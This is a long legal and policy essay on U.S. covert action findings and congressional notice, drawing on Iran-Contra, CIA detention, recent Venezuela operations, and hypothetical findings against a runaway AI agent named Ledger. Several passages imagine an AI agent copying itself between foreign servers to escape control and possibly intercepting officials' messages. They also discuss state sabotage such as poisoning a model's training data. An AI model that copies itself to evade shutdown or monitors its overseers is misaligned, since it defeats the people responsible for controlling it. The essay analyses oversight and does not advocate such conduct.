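This part of the U.S. Code doesn't require the president to name a target, country or method, to set an end date, budget or limit on casualties, or to record the evidence that persuaded him. The Congressional Research Service says that the intelligence agencies' directive on notifying Congress does not apply to covert action, and that section 3093 has no equivalent directive. Officials drafting a finding therefore have no public rule on how specific to be.

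The president can permit one act against one target for a few weeks. He can also sign a standing finding, which stays in force for years and covers many separate operations. Barnes and Pager of the New York Times write in *Donald Trump boat attacks* that administrations often renew the findings they inherit.

Even under a standing finding, the president must notify Congress of any "significant undertaking." Until 2010 the statute gave no guidance on what counted as significant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* quotes the House intelligence committee's complaint, in its report on the 2008 intelligence bill, that it had not been told about a "significant covert action activity." The agency involved said the failure was inadvertent, but the committee called it a violation of the law.

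In 2010 Congress listed six factors the president must consider: risk to life, expanded authority, cost, diplomatic damage, possible exposure of intelligence sources or methods, and whether the activity requires separate notice under the funding rules. The statute doesn't specify how to weigh them, and the president makes the judgment himself.

Only one of the six factors clearly depends on how broad the original finding was. If the president has already approved cyber operations against hostile AI in general, an attack on a tenth cluster does not expand anyone's authority. But sabotaging a Chinese cluster would risk serious diplomatic damage however broad the finding was, so the president should report it. Deleting a runaway agent's copy from a rented server in Jakarta might cost little and endanger nobody, and officials could reasonably decide it was too minor to report.

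### Detention under the 2001 memorandum

Six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification that let the CIA capture and detain people. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) reports that the memorandum covered anyone who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to American people and interests, or who was planning terrorism. The CIA, which previously could detain only specific, named individuals until formal charges came, could now decide whom to hold, on what facts and for how long.

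On October 8, CIA director George Tenet delegated the new powers to two senior officers and told them to put every request and approval in writing. Ten weeks later one of the two, James Pavitt, dropped those requirements. He gave officers in one part of the world, whose name is still secret, a "blanket approval" to decide for themselves who met the standard.

By March 2002, CIA headquarters was telling officers that they could also detain people who were not important but might know something about people who were. Bush's wording did not cover this. In April 2003, an agency lawyer reminded stations abroad that they could not detain someone merely on suspicion of having valuable information.

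The committee counted at least 119 detainees and found that 26 of them did not meet the standard. The 26 include only people whom the CIA itself had judged not to meet it, so the real number may be higher. The CIA replied that the number was "far fewer" than 26 but gave no figure of its own, and conceded that it had taken three to six months to resolve most of these cases. Officers also found a way around the standard. They recommended putting prisoners who they knew did not qualify for CIA detention in another country's cells, although that country had no reason of its own to hold them.

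Bush's September 2001 memorandum did not mention interrogation. That November, CIA headquarters still expected its officers to use methods that American courts would generally accept. The agency began waterboarding in August 2002, once it had the Justice Department's interrogation memos. The CIA's *Approved Interogation Program*, a declassified briefing paper, describes interrogation as a program the agency set up under the September memorandum. The ACLU (2015) quotes later CIA guidance to the same effect. But Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote that the powers Bush approved in September 2001 did not contemplate coercive interrogation.

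Feinstein seems right about the text. Detaining people usually involves questioning them, but nobody reading the memorandum would have expected waterboarding. Adding it was surely a significant change to the operation, and the law already required advance notice of such changes. The committee's leaders heard about the techniques only after the CIA had used them.

### The 2018 cyber finding

In July 2020 Yahoo News reported that President Donald Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that let the CIA approve many disruptive cyber operations itself. The evidence is much weaker than for the 2001 memorandum, because it comes from unnamed former officials and the finding is still secret. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), by the Yahoo report's lead author, reports that officials under President Barack Obama had discussed individual proposals for months or even years. Under the finding,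 a proposal could go "from idea to approval in weeks," and many bypassed the National Security Council entirely. Yahoo News counted at least a dozen operations since the signing.

The finding reportedly named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Gizmodo's *Trump Gave CIA Free Rein in Cyberspace* notes that officials could interpret it to cover others. The finding allowed the CIA to damage or destroy an adversary's infrastructure and to leak stolen data. It also made it easier to attack banks, and lowered the standard of proof for attacking charities, media outlets and other organizations the CIA suspected of working for a hostile intelligence service.

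Treasury officials had always strongly opposed attacks on banks. Previous administrations had ruled out wiping or leaking banking data because a foreign state might retaliate against American banks. If the CIA can approve its own operations, the Treasury may not hear of a proposal in time to object. Some officials told Axios that the changes were a natural development and that a Democratic administration would have made many of them too.

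If the finding is still in force, a president who wants to sabotage a Chinese AI cluster may not have to sign anything new, because the CIA could treat the cluster as an adversary's infrastructure. It might also treat an AI company as a front for Chinese intelligence. The attack would still need to be reported to the intelligence committees if it was a significant undertaking, but someone at the CIA would first have to ask whether it was.

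### The Venezuela authorization

On October 15, 2025, the Times reported that Trump had authorized covert action in Venezuela, and he confirmed it within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025) quotes his two reasons, which were that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from Venezuela.

Public knowledge of the finding's scope comes from anonymous officials, who told Barnes and Pager that the CIA could conduct lethal operations in Venezuela and other operations around the Caribbean. The agency could act against President Nicolás Maduro or his government, alone or alongside a larger military operation. It was not known whether it had planned any specific operation. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* suggested possibilities ranging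 from propaganda and cyberattacks to paramilitary raids and payments meant to provoke a coup. All of these would have fitted the reported terms.

The CIA already had a team in the country. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) cites people briefed on the operation as saying the team had been collecting information on Maduro since August, which did not require a finding. According to Raw Story's *Trump signs off on covert CIA ops*, the Times reported in November, again from unnamed sources, that Trump had approved covert CIA measures that might "prepare a battlefield for further action."

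On December 24 a drone hit a dock that American officials linked to a Venezuelan gang. A government official told The Intercept (2025) that the CIA was responsible and that nobody died. Two other anonymous people attributed the strike to the CIA in an Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried. Trump talked about the strike in public but would not say who carried it out.

Ten days later American forces seized Maduro. A CIA source inside the Venezuelan government had helped track him, according to a person briefed on the operation (CNN, republished by RNZ, 2026). The raid was an acknowledged military operation, so it probably did not need a finding, but the CIA's part in it may have needed one. In the conference report on the 1991 Act, the U.S. Congress noted that the CIA's unattributable support for a military operation might be covert action even when the operation is not. If officials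 described the October finding correctly, it already covered that support.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a member of the Gang of Eight, would normally have been entitled to see the finding. But he said in *Ranking Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee weighs in on Venezuela* (Sudol, 2026) that he was never briefed on the mission. On the day of the raid, Himes (2026) said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had repeatedly denied to Congress that the administration wanted to force regime change. Officials had privately told reporters since at least October that the administration wanted Maduro gone. A legislator who read a finding with the reported scope would have known that the CIA might act against Maduro, but not that soldiers were about to take him from Caracas.

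### Reasons to write a broad finding

A broad finding would have advantages in an AI emergency. A runaway agent could copy itself from Singapore to Jakarta before an aide finished drafting a finding that named only the Singapore address. Engineers are better able than the president to recognize the agent and choose a method. An operation against it might involve hundreds of small steps that no president could sensibly approve one at a time.

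The president can already decide at once and complete the written finding within 48 hours, so speed is a weaker argument for a standing finding than it appears. The delays under Obama came from arguments over whether to act, and a standing finding saves time mainly by skipping those arguments.

Moving targets are harder to cover, but the president can name the agent instead of the building. If he authorizes action against "any server outside the United States that is running this model's weights," his officials can follow the agent anywhere abroad without gaining power over other AI systems. They would still need a reliable way to tell a copy from a similar model.

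Even under a standing finding, the president must report significant undertakings, and agencies must keep the committees informed throughout. Critics therefore overstate the legal position when they object that legislators hear about a category once and never about the act that matters. In 1989 and 1990, the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed every covert action program each quarter. A quarterly review can catch a program that is drifting, as the CIA's detentions were by March 2002, but it comes too late for an operation that lasts an afternoon.

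The committees also depend on officials to volunteer information. In October 2025 Himes and Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had not given Congress basic facts about the intelligence agencies' role in the boat strikes (Office of Mark Warner, *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency*, 2025). Because the strikes were military, the complaint concerned the general reporting duty, but the duty to keep the committees informed about covert action is similarly worded.

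Broad licenses can also go to private companies. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*, reports that in August Trump authorized vetted American companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal organizations. His memorandum approves action against a whole category of targets, as a broad covert action finding would, though it is not itself a finding. That category would presumably include a foreign gang that used an AI agent to extort hospitals.

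### Two findings for the same agent

Suppose the agent that broke into the hospitals is now running in a data center in Singapore, and government lawyers have decided that secretly stopping it there would be covert action. Investigators call it Ledger. The president could sign this invented finding:

> I find that the following action is necessary to support the foreign policy objective of stopping attacks from foreign territory on hospitals and utilities in the United States and allied countries, and is important to national security. The CIA and the NSA may disable the AI agent known as Ledger in Hall 3 of the Tuas West data center, Singapore, by canceling its credentials and corrupting the copies of its weights stored there. They may not damage other tenants' equipment or data. No third party will take part. This authority ends 30 days from today.

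Or he could sign this one:

> I find that measures to prevent hostile or uncontrolled AI from threatening the United States or its allies are necessary to support the foreign policy objective of international stability and important to national security. The CIA, the NSA and the Department of Energy may take such measures outside the United States. The director of the CIA may approve individual operations. Third parties may take part.

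Both appear to contain everything section 3093 requires. The table shows what each would allow twelve months later if the president had given Congress no further notice.

| Action in month twelve | Finding that names Ledger | Finding on "hostile or uncontrolled AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Disable Ledger again in the same hall | No. The authority ended 11 months ago | Yes, unless officials judge it significant |
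| Delete a copy of Ledger from a server in Jakarta | No | Yes, unless officials judge it significant |
| Plant false stories in the foreign press about a foreign AI company | No | Yes, if the aim is not to influence Americans and officials think exposure would do little harm |
| Pay a foreign engineer to put faulty data into a model's training | No | Only if officials judge it not significant, which is doubtful |
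| Sabotage a training cluster in China | No | No. The finding covers it, but the diplomatic risk calls for new notice |
| Cut the cooling in a foreign data center that also serves a hospital | No | No. The finding covers it, but the risk to life calls for new notice |
| Disable a server in Ohio | No | No. The finding covers only measures abroad |

The narrow finding has a drawback. If Ledger reappeared in the same hall after a year, the president would have to sign a new finding and report it. Under the broad one, officials would decide whether the operations they planned were significant enough to report to Congress. If the president had limited notice of the broad finding to the Gang of Eight, he would have had to justify the limit twice during the year, but he would only have had to explain the need for secrecy, not what the agencies had done.

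"Hostile or uncontrolled" is also very vague. A model that anyone can download is arguably uncontrolled, because its developer cannot recall it. Bush's standard for detention was more precise, and the CIA still held 26 people who did not meet it.

### Recognizing an open-ended license

A legislator with ten minutes to read a finding could try to think of something that the CIA is able to do abroad to an AI company and that the finding would rule out. If nothing comes to mind, the president has signed an open-ended license. The wording offers other signs:

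- The objective has no finishing point. Officials can tell when they have disabled an agent, but they can go on "preventing" or "countering" AI threats forever.
- The president describes the target as a type, and the people who want to act decide what belongs to it.
- He lists no methods, or puts "including" in front of the list.
- An official below the president approves individual operations and can delegate that power further.
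- There is no end date, and no date by which the president must reconsider the finding.
- Third parties may take part, with no limit on who they are or what they may do.
- The written objective differs from the reasons that the president gives in public.
- The president authorizes a first step without addressing the obvious next one. Bush let the CIA take prisoners without specifying how it could question them. A president might similarly let the NSA seize control of a foreign laboratory's model without specifying whether it could then use the model.

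## Telling Congress: who is told and when

Once the president has signed a finding, he has three ways to tell Congress about it.

| Whom he tells first | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both intelligence committees | Before the operation starts | None. This is the normal route |
| The Gang of Eight | Before the operation starts | He must determine that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests require it, give written reasons, and revisit the limit every 180 days |
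| Nobody | After the operation starts | He must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no advance notice |

Advance notice lets legislators advise the president while he can still change his mind. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) that these private discussions have to replace the public debate that normally precedes a major foreign policy decision. It warned that a president would defeat their purpose by waiting until the last moment. But his duty to report begins only when he approves the finding, and the committee accepted that agencies could plan before then. The CIA could therefore spend three weeks preparing to wreck a foreign computing cluster, and the president could sign the finding and call the committees' leaders ten minutes before the attack.

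The senators who created the Gang of Eight in 1980 meant the eight to tell the full intelligence committees eventually. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the eight would decide when, under procedures the committees would write. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in either committee's rules. Legislators who had taken part said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures existed.

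The Congressional Research Service says a president who gives no advance notice must later tell the full committees, but that view is also open to dispute. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in 1991 that he could also limit late notice to the Gang of Eight. The wording of the statute favors the Congressional Research Service, but a president who wants to limit late notice this way can quote the committee, which helped draft the law.

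### The hostage crisis and the 1980 compromise

President Carter kept two operations from Congress during the crisis that began when Iranians overran the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. In one, the CIA got out six Americans who had escaped and were hiding with Canadian diplomats. CBS broke the story on January 29, 1980, days after the rescue. According to the CIA's *Testimony on Iran Findings Before HPSCI Subcommittee on Oversight, 7 February 1980* (1980), an official rushed to brief the House committee's chairman, Edward Boland, before the State Department's noon press conference. That same day, a House subcommittee held a briefing on all outstanding findings. Representative Les Aspin had helped set its agenda without knowing about a special finding dated January 23, presumably the one for the escape.

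The CIA later searched its files for evidence that Canada had asked it not to tell Congress. It found no record from the time of such a request, though it noted that officers had not written down several aspects of the operation.

Carter also did not tell Congress in advance about the failed attempt in April to rescue the remaining hostages. Stansfield Turner, his director of central intelligence, briefed the committees afterward, and most members reportedly understood. These are the best cases for delayed notice, because lives depended on secrecy and Congress heard soon after the operations ended.

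The 1980 oversight law, which Congress was writing at the time, required notice "in a timely fashion" without defining the phrase, and qualified the whole duty by referring to the constitutional powers of both branches. The congressional committees that later investigated Iran-Contra described this as a compromise that let the two sides continue to disagree. Huddleston believed the president could skip advance notice only when there was no time to give it. Senator Daniel Inouye could imagine only one such case, an attack on the country that required an immediate response. The statute included neither senator's view. The bill passed the Senate 89 to 1, and the one opponent, William Proxmire, complained that the reporting provision was the bill's largest loophole.

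### Ten months of silence on Iran

On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that approved direct arms sales to Iran, and he told nobody in Congress. That June, the leaders of the Senate committee met CIA director William Casey, who knew about the finding, to review an agreement on notice that they had made after the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbors. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) reports that all of them thought the system was working well. Casey also signed an addition promising the committee advance notice when an existing operation first supplied significant military equipment, according to *Covert Action* (Cumming, 2006).

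Congress learned of the sales in November, after a Beirut weekly published the story. It learned of an earlier finding, from December 1985, only when John Poindexter, Reagan's former national security adviser, had to testify under a grant of immunity.

The administration said it had not told Congress because it feared a leak could endanger American hostages in Lebanon. In the Congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the majority rejected this explanation, noting that the intelligence committees often kept secrets on which American lives depended and that the hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive. Officials had also shared the information with Israeli businessmen, American citizens without security clearances, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. The majority concluded that the administration had not told Congress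 because it expected Congress to object. In extracts printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the majority added that the officials responsible felt threatened by others in the government knowing what they were doing.

That conclusion is an inference about motive, but the list of people who did know strongly supports it. The minority on the Congressional Iran-Contra committees called the affair mistakes in judgment and saw no constitutional crisis. Even if they were right, advance notice would have given someone in Congress a chance to point out the mistakes.

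The majority found that White House staff had broken the notice law by secretly supporting the Nicaraguan rebels, because Reagan had never decided to delay notice of that operation. He had decided to delay notice of the arms sales, so the majority said only that he had "abused" the statute's flexibility in that case. Because Congress had set no deadline, even a ten-month delay was not clearly a violation.

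### The 1986 opinion and the constitutional argument

A month after the story broke, Charles Cooper, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote *The President's Compliance with the Timely Notification Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) to defend the delay. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power," and Cooper read this to include any power over foreign affairs that the Constitution does not assign to someone else. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He also quoted John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that the president should be able to manage intelligence as prudence suggested.

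Cooper argued that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are central to this power, so Congress cannot take control of them away from the president. He also argued that lawyers should read any vague statute on the subject to leave the president the most discretion. Because "in a timely fashion" is vague, Cooper concluded that the president could wait until telling Congress would no longer endanger the operation, which gave him "virtually unfettered discretion to choose the right moment."

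Cooper admitted in a footnote that he had written under severe time pressure and had not tried to analyze the arguments on both sides. In another footnote, he acknowledged that the Court's remarks in *Curtiss-Wright* might not be binding, because Congress had authorized what the president did in that case. He still thought the remarks were essential to the decision.

Turner testified in 1980 that the executive branch should generally tell Congress about long operations at the start. Cooper replied that such a rule would push presidents toward quick military action and away from slow diplomacy. He added that if several operations were closely enough connected, the president could treat them as one and delay notice until all were complete.

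The argument for a deadline begins with Congress's powers to fund covert action and to declare war. Legislators cannot use either power sensibly if they do not know about a secret operation, which can draw the country into open fighting. A deadline also takes little from the president, since the committees cannot veto an operation. At a Senate hearing in December 1987, Senator William Cohen asked Cooper how legislators could tell whether a president was using his exclusive powers properly if nobody told them what he had done.

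In his draft statement for that hearing, Cooper argued that Congress, as a legislative body, does not need details of nearly every operation within a fixed time, and could want such fast notice only if it meant to interfere. William Barr, who succeeded him at OLC, argued in 1989 that Congress also could not impose notice requirements by attaching them to the CIA's funding.

Former CIA leaders disagreed about a fixed deadline. Turner and William Colby opposed a House bill that set a 48-hour limit. John McMahon, a former deputy director, wanted the 48-hour rule to apply in all circumstances. In November 1985 he had discovered that the CIA had flown weapons to Iran without a finding.

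Cooper's argument is persuasive for a rescue in progress, when a leak could kill people within hours, but much weaker for ten months of arms sales. Even Barr, in a draft letter defending the opinion, wrote that the president must tell Congress once the need for secrecy has passed. No court has ruled on how long the president may wait.

### What "a few days" came to mean

In August 1987 Reagan promised to notify Congress within two working days "in all but the most exceptional circumstances." Cohen wanted a deadline in law, but the House did not vote on the 48-hour bill that the Senate passed in 1988. In April 1989 he offered to drop the deadline if President George H. W. Bush's White House agreed that "timely" meant within a few days and withdrew Cooper's opinion. Otherwise he would try to stop the CIA from spending its contingency reserve on any covert action that congressional committees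 had not approved in advance. In July the Senate committee unanimously backed a milder version, which barred use of the reserve only when the president had given no advance notice. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney urged the White House to threaten a veto.

On October 30, 1989, Bush wrote to the committee's leaders that he expected to give advance notice in almost every case, and otherwise to give notice "within a few days." If he waited longer, he said, he would be relying on his constitutional authority. He did not withdraw Cooper's opinion. He sent the House committee's leaders similar letters the following August.

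The House of Representatives' *Conference Report on S. 2834* (1990), on the final text of that year's intelligence bill, tried to turn his expectation into a rule. It "categorically" rejected Cooper's opinion and said that the president could skip advance notice only when he had to act immediately, and must then report within a few days.

Bush refused to sign the bill. His main objection in the *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) was to another clause, which counted asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. He thought it would discourage sensitive diplomatic conversations. He also complained that the legislators had undercut the agreement on timing by leaving no room for exceptions. Congress dropped the clause on requests the next year.

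The two sides were still arguing over a few words in June 1991. The papers in Rademaker's *Letter to Senator Murkowski on Timely Notice Report Language* (1991) show that White House officials feared the effect of Congress describing "within a few days" as the meaning of the statute. A longer delay would then break the law even when the president relied on the Constitution, and an independent counsel, a prosecutor outside the Justice Department's normal control, might investigate. The law that provided for such prosecutors expired in 1999, so a president today faces less risk of such an investigation.

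Congress kept the existing wording on when the president must notify the intelligence committees. In the 1991 conference report, it endorsed "within a few days" as consistent with the provision's meaning and intent. But legislators conceded that their reading could not bind the president if the Constitution let him wait longer, and that only the courts could settle that question. In his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), Bush said the new provision made no substantive change to the requirement.

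"Within a few days" is still the best reading of the statute, because the legislators who wrote the final text endorsed it and President Bush, who signed it, had said he would normally follow it. But the phrase appears only in a committee report and in Bush's letters, which do not bind his successors. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, told senators he would consider resigning if a delay lasted longer than a few days, but later directors do not have to make the same promise.

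### Missed and uneven notice

Sometimes officials fail to report a covert action. After the House intelligence committee complained in 2007 that it had not been told about a significant one, it proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action program at least once every three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An audit could uncover operations that officials had forgotten to report, but perhaps only years after they ended.

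Officials have also disagreed about which notice rules applied to the CIA's interrogation program. Dennis Blair, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the program was not a covert action and that officials should not have limited notice of it to the Gang of Eight (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Former CIA director Michael Hayden said that it "began life as a covert action." Blair had not yet seen the classified records, so Hayden was probably better informed. Still, if senior officials can disagree about this years later, the excluded legislators have little chance of checking whether a president was entitled to exclude them.

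Some senior legislators learned of two recent military operations only after they had begun. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Pete Hegseth said that officials had notified Congress once the planes were safely out. Press reports indicated that the Republican leaders of the House and Senate had been told beforehand, but that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, had not. Republican leaders and Himes said they were not told in advance about the January 2026 raid in Venezuela.

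Both were acknowledged military operations, so failing to warn the intelligence committees did not violate section 3093. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities "in every possible instance" and to report in writing within 48 hours of doing so. He can file that report after the fighting is over. He also has more freedom to choose whom to call first than he does under the covert action rules, because the Gang of Eight includes leaders of both parties.

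### When the operation is shorter than the delay

The Iran arms sales continued for more than a year, so even notice three months late could have stopped many of the shipments. But if the CIA wipes a foreign laboratory's model weights on Monday and tells the committees on Thursday, the committees cannot restore the weights, though they can still demand an explanation and oppose the next operation.

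The table assumes that the president gives no advance notice and informs the committees on the third day.

| Secret action abroad | Likely length | What legislators could still influence on day three |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights from a server | Minutes | Only what happens next, unless the owner has a backup |
| Cutting a data center's cooling | Hours | Whether to do it again, and how to handle retaliation |
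| Feeding faulty data into a model's training | Weeks or months | Most of the operation |
| Keeping control of a foreign cluster | Months | Nearly all of it, including when to give the cluster back |
| Hunting an AI agent from server to server | Unknown | Every deletion after the third day |

A limit of a few days therefore works well for a long seizure but hardly at all for a quick act of sabotage. Under Cooper's rule, legislators might not influence long operations either, because the president could wait to tell them until an operation was over. He could treat the hunt for an AI agent as a single operation and say nothing until his officials had deleted the last copy, which they might never be sure they had done.

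A defender of delayed notice could argue that Congress made the exception for this kind of emergency. If an agent is copying itself to new servers every few minutes, the president may have to act before anyone can reach eight legislators. Huddleston would probably have accepted that reason for delay. Even if the agent might be able to intercept officials' messages and calls, the officials could still send someone to the Capitol in person.

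But many operations that end quickly take a long time to prepare. Officials who need weeks to get into a foreign cluster's control systems have time to brief the Gang of Eight before they use that access. Even the hurried June 2026 order against Anthropic came after an afternoon of phone calls with the company. Engineers may also be able to split an operation in two, cutting a server off from the network at once and deleting the weights later. The president could then tell legislators before the deletion, which nobody can reverse.

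## What briefed legislators have been able to do

Neither the Gang of Eight nor the intelligence committees can veto a finding, so legislators who object can only try to make the operation more difficult or awkward for the president. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers believe an administration would have to think carefully before going ahead over legislators' objections. How much weight those objections carry depends on what the legislators could do next.

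### Ways to object

| Way to object | Whose agreement it takes | What it costs | How often members have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Nobody's | Little, but the president can ignore it | Unknown, since most protests leave no public record |
| Letter | Nobody's, or a committee majority's | It proves that the member knew | Regularly |
| Committee vote against a finding | A committee majority's | Blame if events go badly | Rarely in public. The best-known vote was in 1988 |
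| Ban on funds | Both chambers' and the president's, or two-thirds of each chamber | Months of work, and usually the secret itself | Several times, including Angola and Nicaragua |
| Closed session | In the Senate, two members'; in the House, a majority's | The whole chamber learns the secret | Four times in the House since 1830, twice about Nicaragua |
| Formal disclosure of secrets | A committee's, then the chamber's if the president objects | An open break with the president | In the House, twice in 2018; in the Senate, apparently never over a president's objection |
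| Speech revealing a secret | Nobody's | Possible loss of a committee seat, or expulsion | Very rarely |

A member of the Gang of Eight can protest or write a letter without telling other legislators. Most stronger measures require colleagues to know about the operation. For instance, the eight could urge the committees not to refill the CIA's contingency reserve, but they would have to explain why. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that members in these briefings cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues, and that officials have sometimes given them no chance to approve or disapprove.

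The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the government could not prosecute him for this, but that the protection did not cover arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. The Senate could still have punished him. A legislator who revealed a plan to trap a runaway AI agent would also warn the agent, so the protection is more useful for exposing a bad legal argument than for stopping an operation that really needs secrecy.

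The Senate has a slower procedure for publishing classified information. If its intelligence committee votes to publish, the president has five days to object in writing, and the full Senate can then decide. In 1975, before this procedure existed, the Church committee wanted to publish its report on assassination plots, and President Ford objected. According to the CIA's history, the committee took the question to a secret session of the Senate, noted an "absence of disapproval" and published. Two months later the House voted 246 to 124 to keep a similar committee's report secret unless Ford cleared it, and somebody leaked it to the journalist Daniel Schorr.

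### Surveillance, interrogation and a hidden program

Officials began briefing a few congressional leaders on the NSA's warrantless surveillance on October 25, 2001. The inspectors general who reviewed the program counted about 49 briefings of legislators and their staff by January 2007, 17 of them before the press exposed the program in December 2005. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA for most of that time and gave briefings himself, told the inspectors general that, as he recalled, nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping the program. Senator Jay Rockefeller did put his concerns in a letter in 2003, but the program continued.

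On March 10, 2004, hours before Alberto Gonzales went to John Ashcroft's hospital room, the White House called in congressional leaders to discuss the Justice Department's objections to the surveillance. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that it should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, three of the Democrats present, denied that they had reached a consensus. Gonzales wrote his notes a few days after the meeting, and there is no agreed record of it. A president can therefore present a silent or worried legislator as a supporter.

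The administration also probably should not have limited these briefings at all. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the incoming director of national intelligence, and Leon Panetta, the incoming CIA director, told senators that the surveillance program was not a covert action, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If they were right, the Gang of Eight rule, which covers only covert actions, did not apply.

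The CIA first briefed the intelligence committees' leaders on its interrogation techniques in September 2002, a month after it began waterboarding. Nancy Pelosi later said that officers had told her they were not waterboarding detainees. Porter Goss, a Republican who attended the same briefing, remembered it differently. The CIA's list of briefings showed four for Senator Bob Graham, but he checked his notebooks and found only one, and the agency conceded the error.

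The rest of the Senate committee heard about the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the program. In its 2014 report, the committee found that the CIA had repeatedly given it inaccurate information. Officials said they had held fewer than 100 people, while the committee counted at least 119. It also checked the 20 successes that the CIA had most often credited to the techniques and found each account wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed much of this, but the difference in the number of prisoners doesn't depend on whether the techniques worked.

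Notifying more legislators did produce a stronger response. By early 2008 both chambers had passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed it, and the House vote to override him, 225 to 188, fell well short of the required two-thirds. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009.

Legislators can use these powers only if they know about a program. On June 23, 2009, Panetta, by then the CIA's director, learned of a counterterrorism program that the agency had kept from Congress since 2001. He canceled it and told both committees the next day. Press reports described it as a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and the CIA had never carried it out. Senator Dianne Feinstein said Panetta had told the committee that Vice President Dick Cheney ordered the secrecy. Republicans argued that the program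 had never advanced far enough to require notice. Whether or not the law required notice, no legislator could object for almost eight years, and the committees learned of the program from a new director, not through their own oversight.

### Plans that members stopped or narrowed

The clearest reported case of legislators stopping a plan in private involves Suriname, a small South American country then under military rule. ABC Nightline (1983) reported that CIA director William Casey told both intelligence committees in December 1982 of a plan to overthrow its government, and that the administration dropped it after heated opposition. Ted Koppel, the host, said the committee members had rejected the plan almost unanimously. The New York Times reported that its own sources had confirmed the story.

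The White House and the CIA would not comment, and ABC's sources were in Congress, where people had reason to claim credit. The political scientists Nedal and Schramm, in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (2024), found that the available documents show officials were interested in replacing the regime but show no steps toward doing so. This could mean that Congress stopped the plan or that the administration never took it very seriously.

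The Panama case is better documented. In 1988 President Reagan signed a finding that let the CIA work with Panamanian officers to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate committee had supported two milder findings, but it voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw this one. Members worried the operation could lead to Noriega's death. The administration thought they were overreacting, but it promised in writing to warn Noriega if the CIA's partners planned to assassinate him.

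The promise lasted about a year, until President George H. W. Bush told the committee in 1989 that it no longer applied and the committee gave way. When Panamanian officers failed in a coup that October, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, blamed the senators on television for having restricted the administration. Boren replied that the senators had approved all the money and authority the administration had asked for. A legislator who objects to sabotaging a dangerous AI system should expect to be blamed in the same way if the system later causes harm.

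In 2004 the George W. Bush administration proposed secret CIA help for candidates it favored in Iraq's coming election. According to Rediff's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down* (2004), which cites Time magazine, legislators from both parties raised questions, Pelosi confronted national security adviser Condoleezza Rice, and the White House had to scale the plan back.

The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the interference went ahead anyway. According to the NZ Herald's summary of his account, the White House dropped the CIA plan because of Pelosi, then ran operations "off the books." Democracy Now!'s *Sy Hersh Charges Bush Admin Interfered in Iraq Elecs* adds that these operations reportedly used retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not necessarily appropriated. A National Security Council spokesperson denied this and said the administration had rescinded the proposal because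 of opposition in Congress. Hersh relied on unnamed former officials, so his charge is uncertain. But he and the spokesperson agree that objections from Congress ended the official plan, which makes this the best-supported example of a private protest that worked.

Legislators have also won smaller concessions by writing letters. After President Carter approved a covert program in Nicaragua in 1979, officials refused to brief the committees on what the CIA was doing under it, citing a "presidential embargo." Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, wrote an angry letter to the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, and Turner persuaded the White House to lift the embargo.

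### Cutting off the money

The bans on funding covert operations in Angola and Nicaragua are much better documented, because Congress had to vote on them. Briefed members started both efforts, which succeeded only once the operations were no longer secret. Senator Dick Clark, who had received notice of the Angola operation, traveled to Africa in August 1975 and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of the factions the CIA was backing. In November, CIA director William Colby admitted in a closed session that the United States was supplying arms. The New York Times reported his testimony the next day, and the ban followed within about three months.

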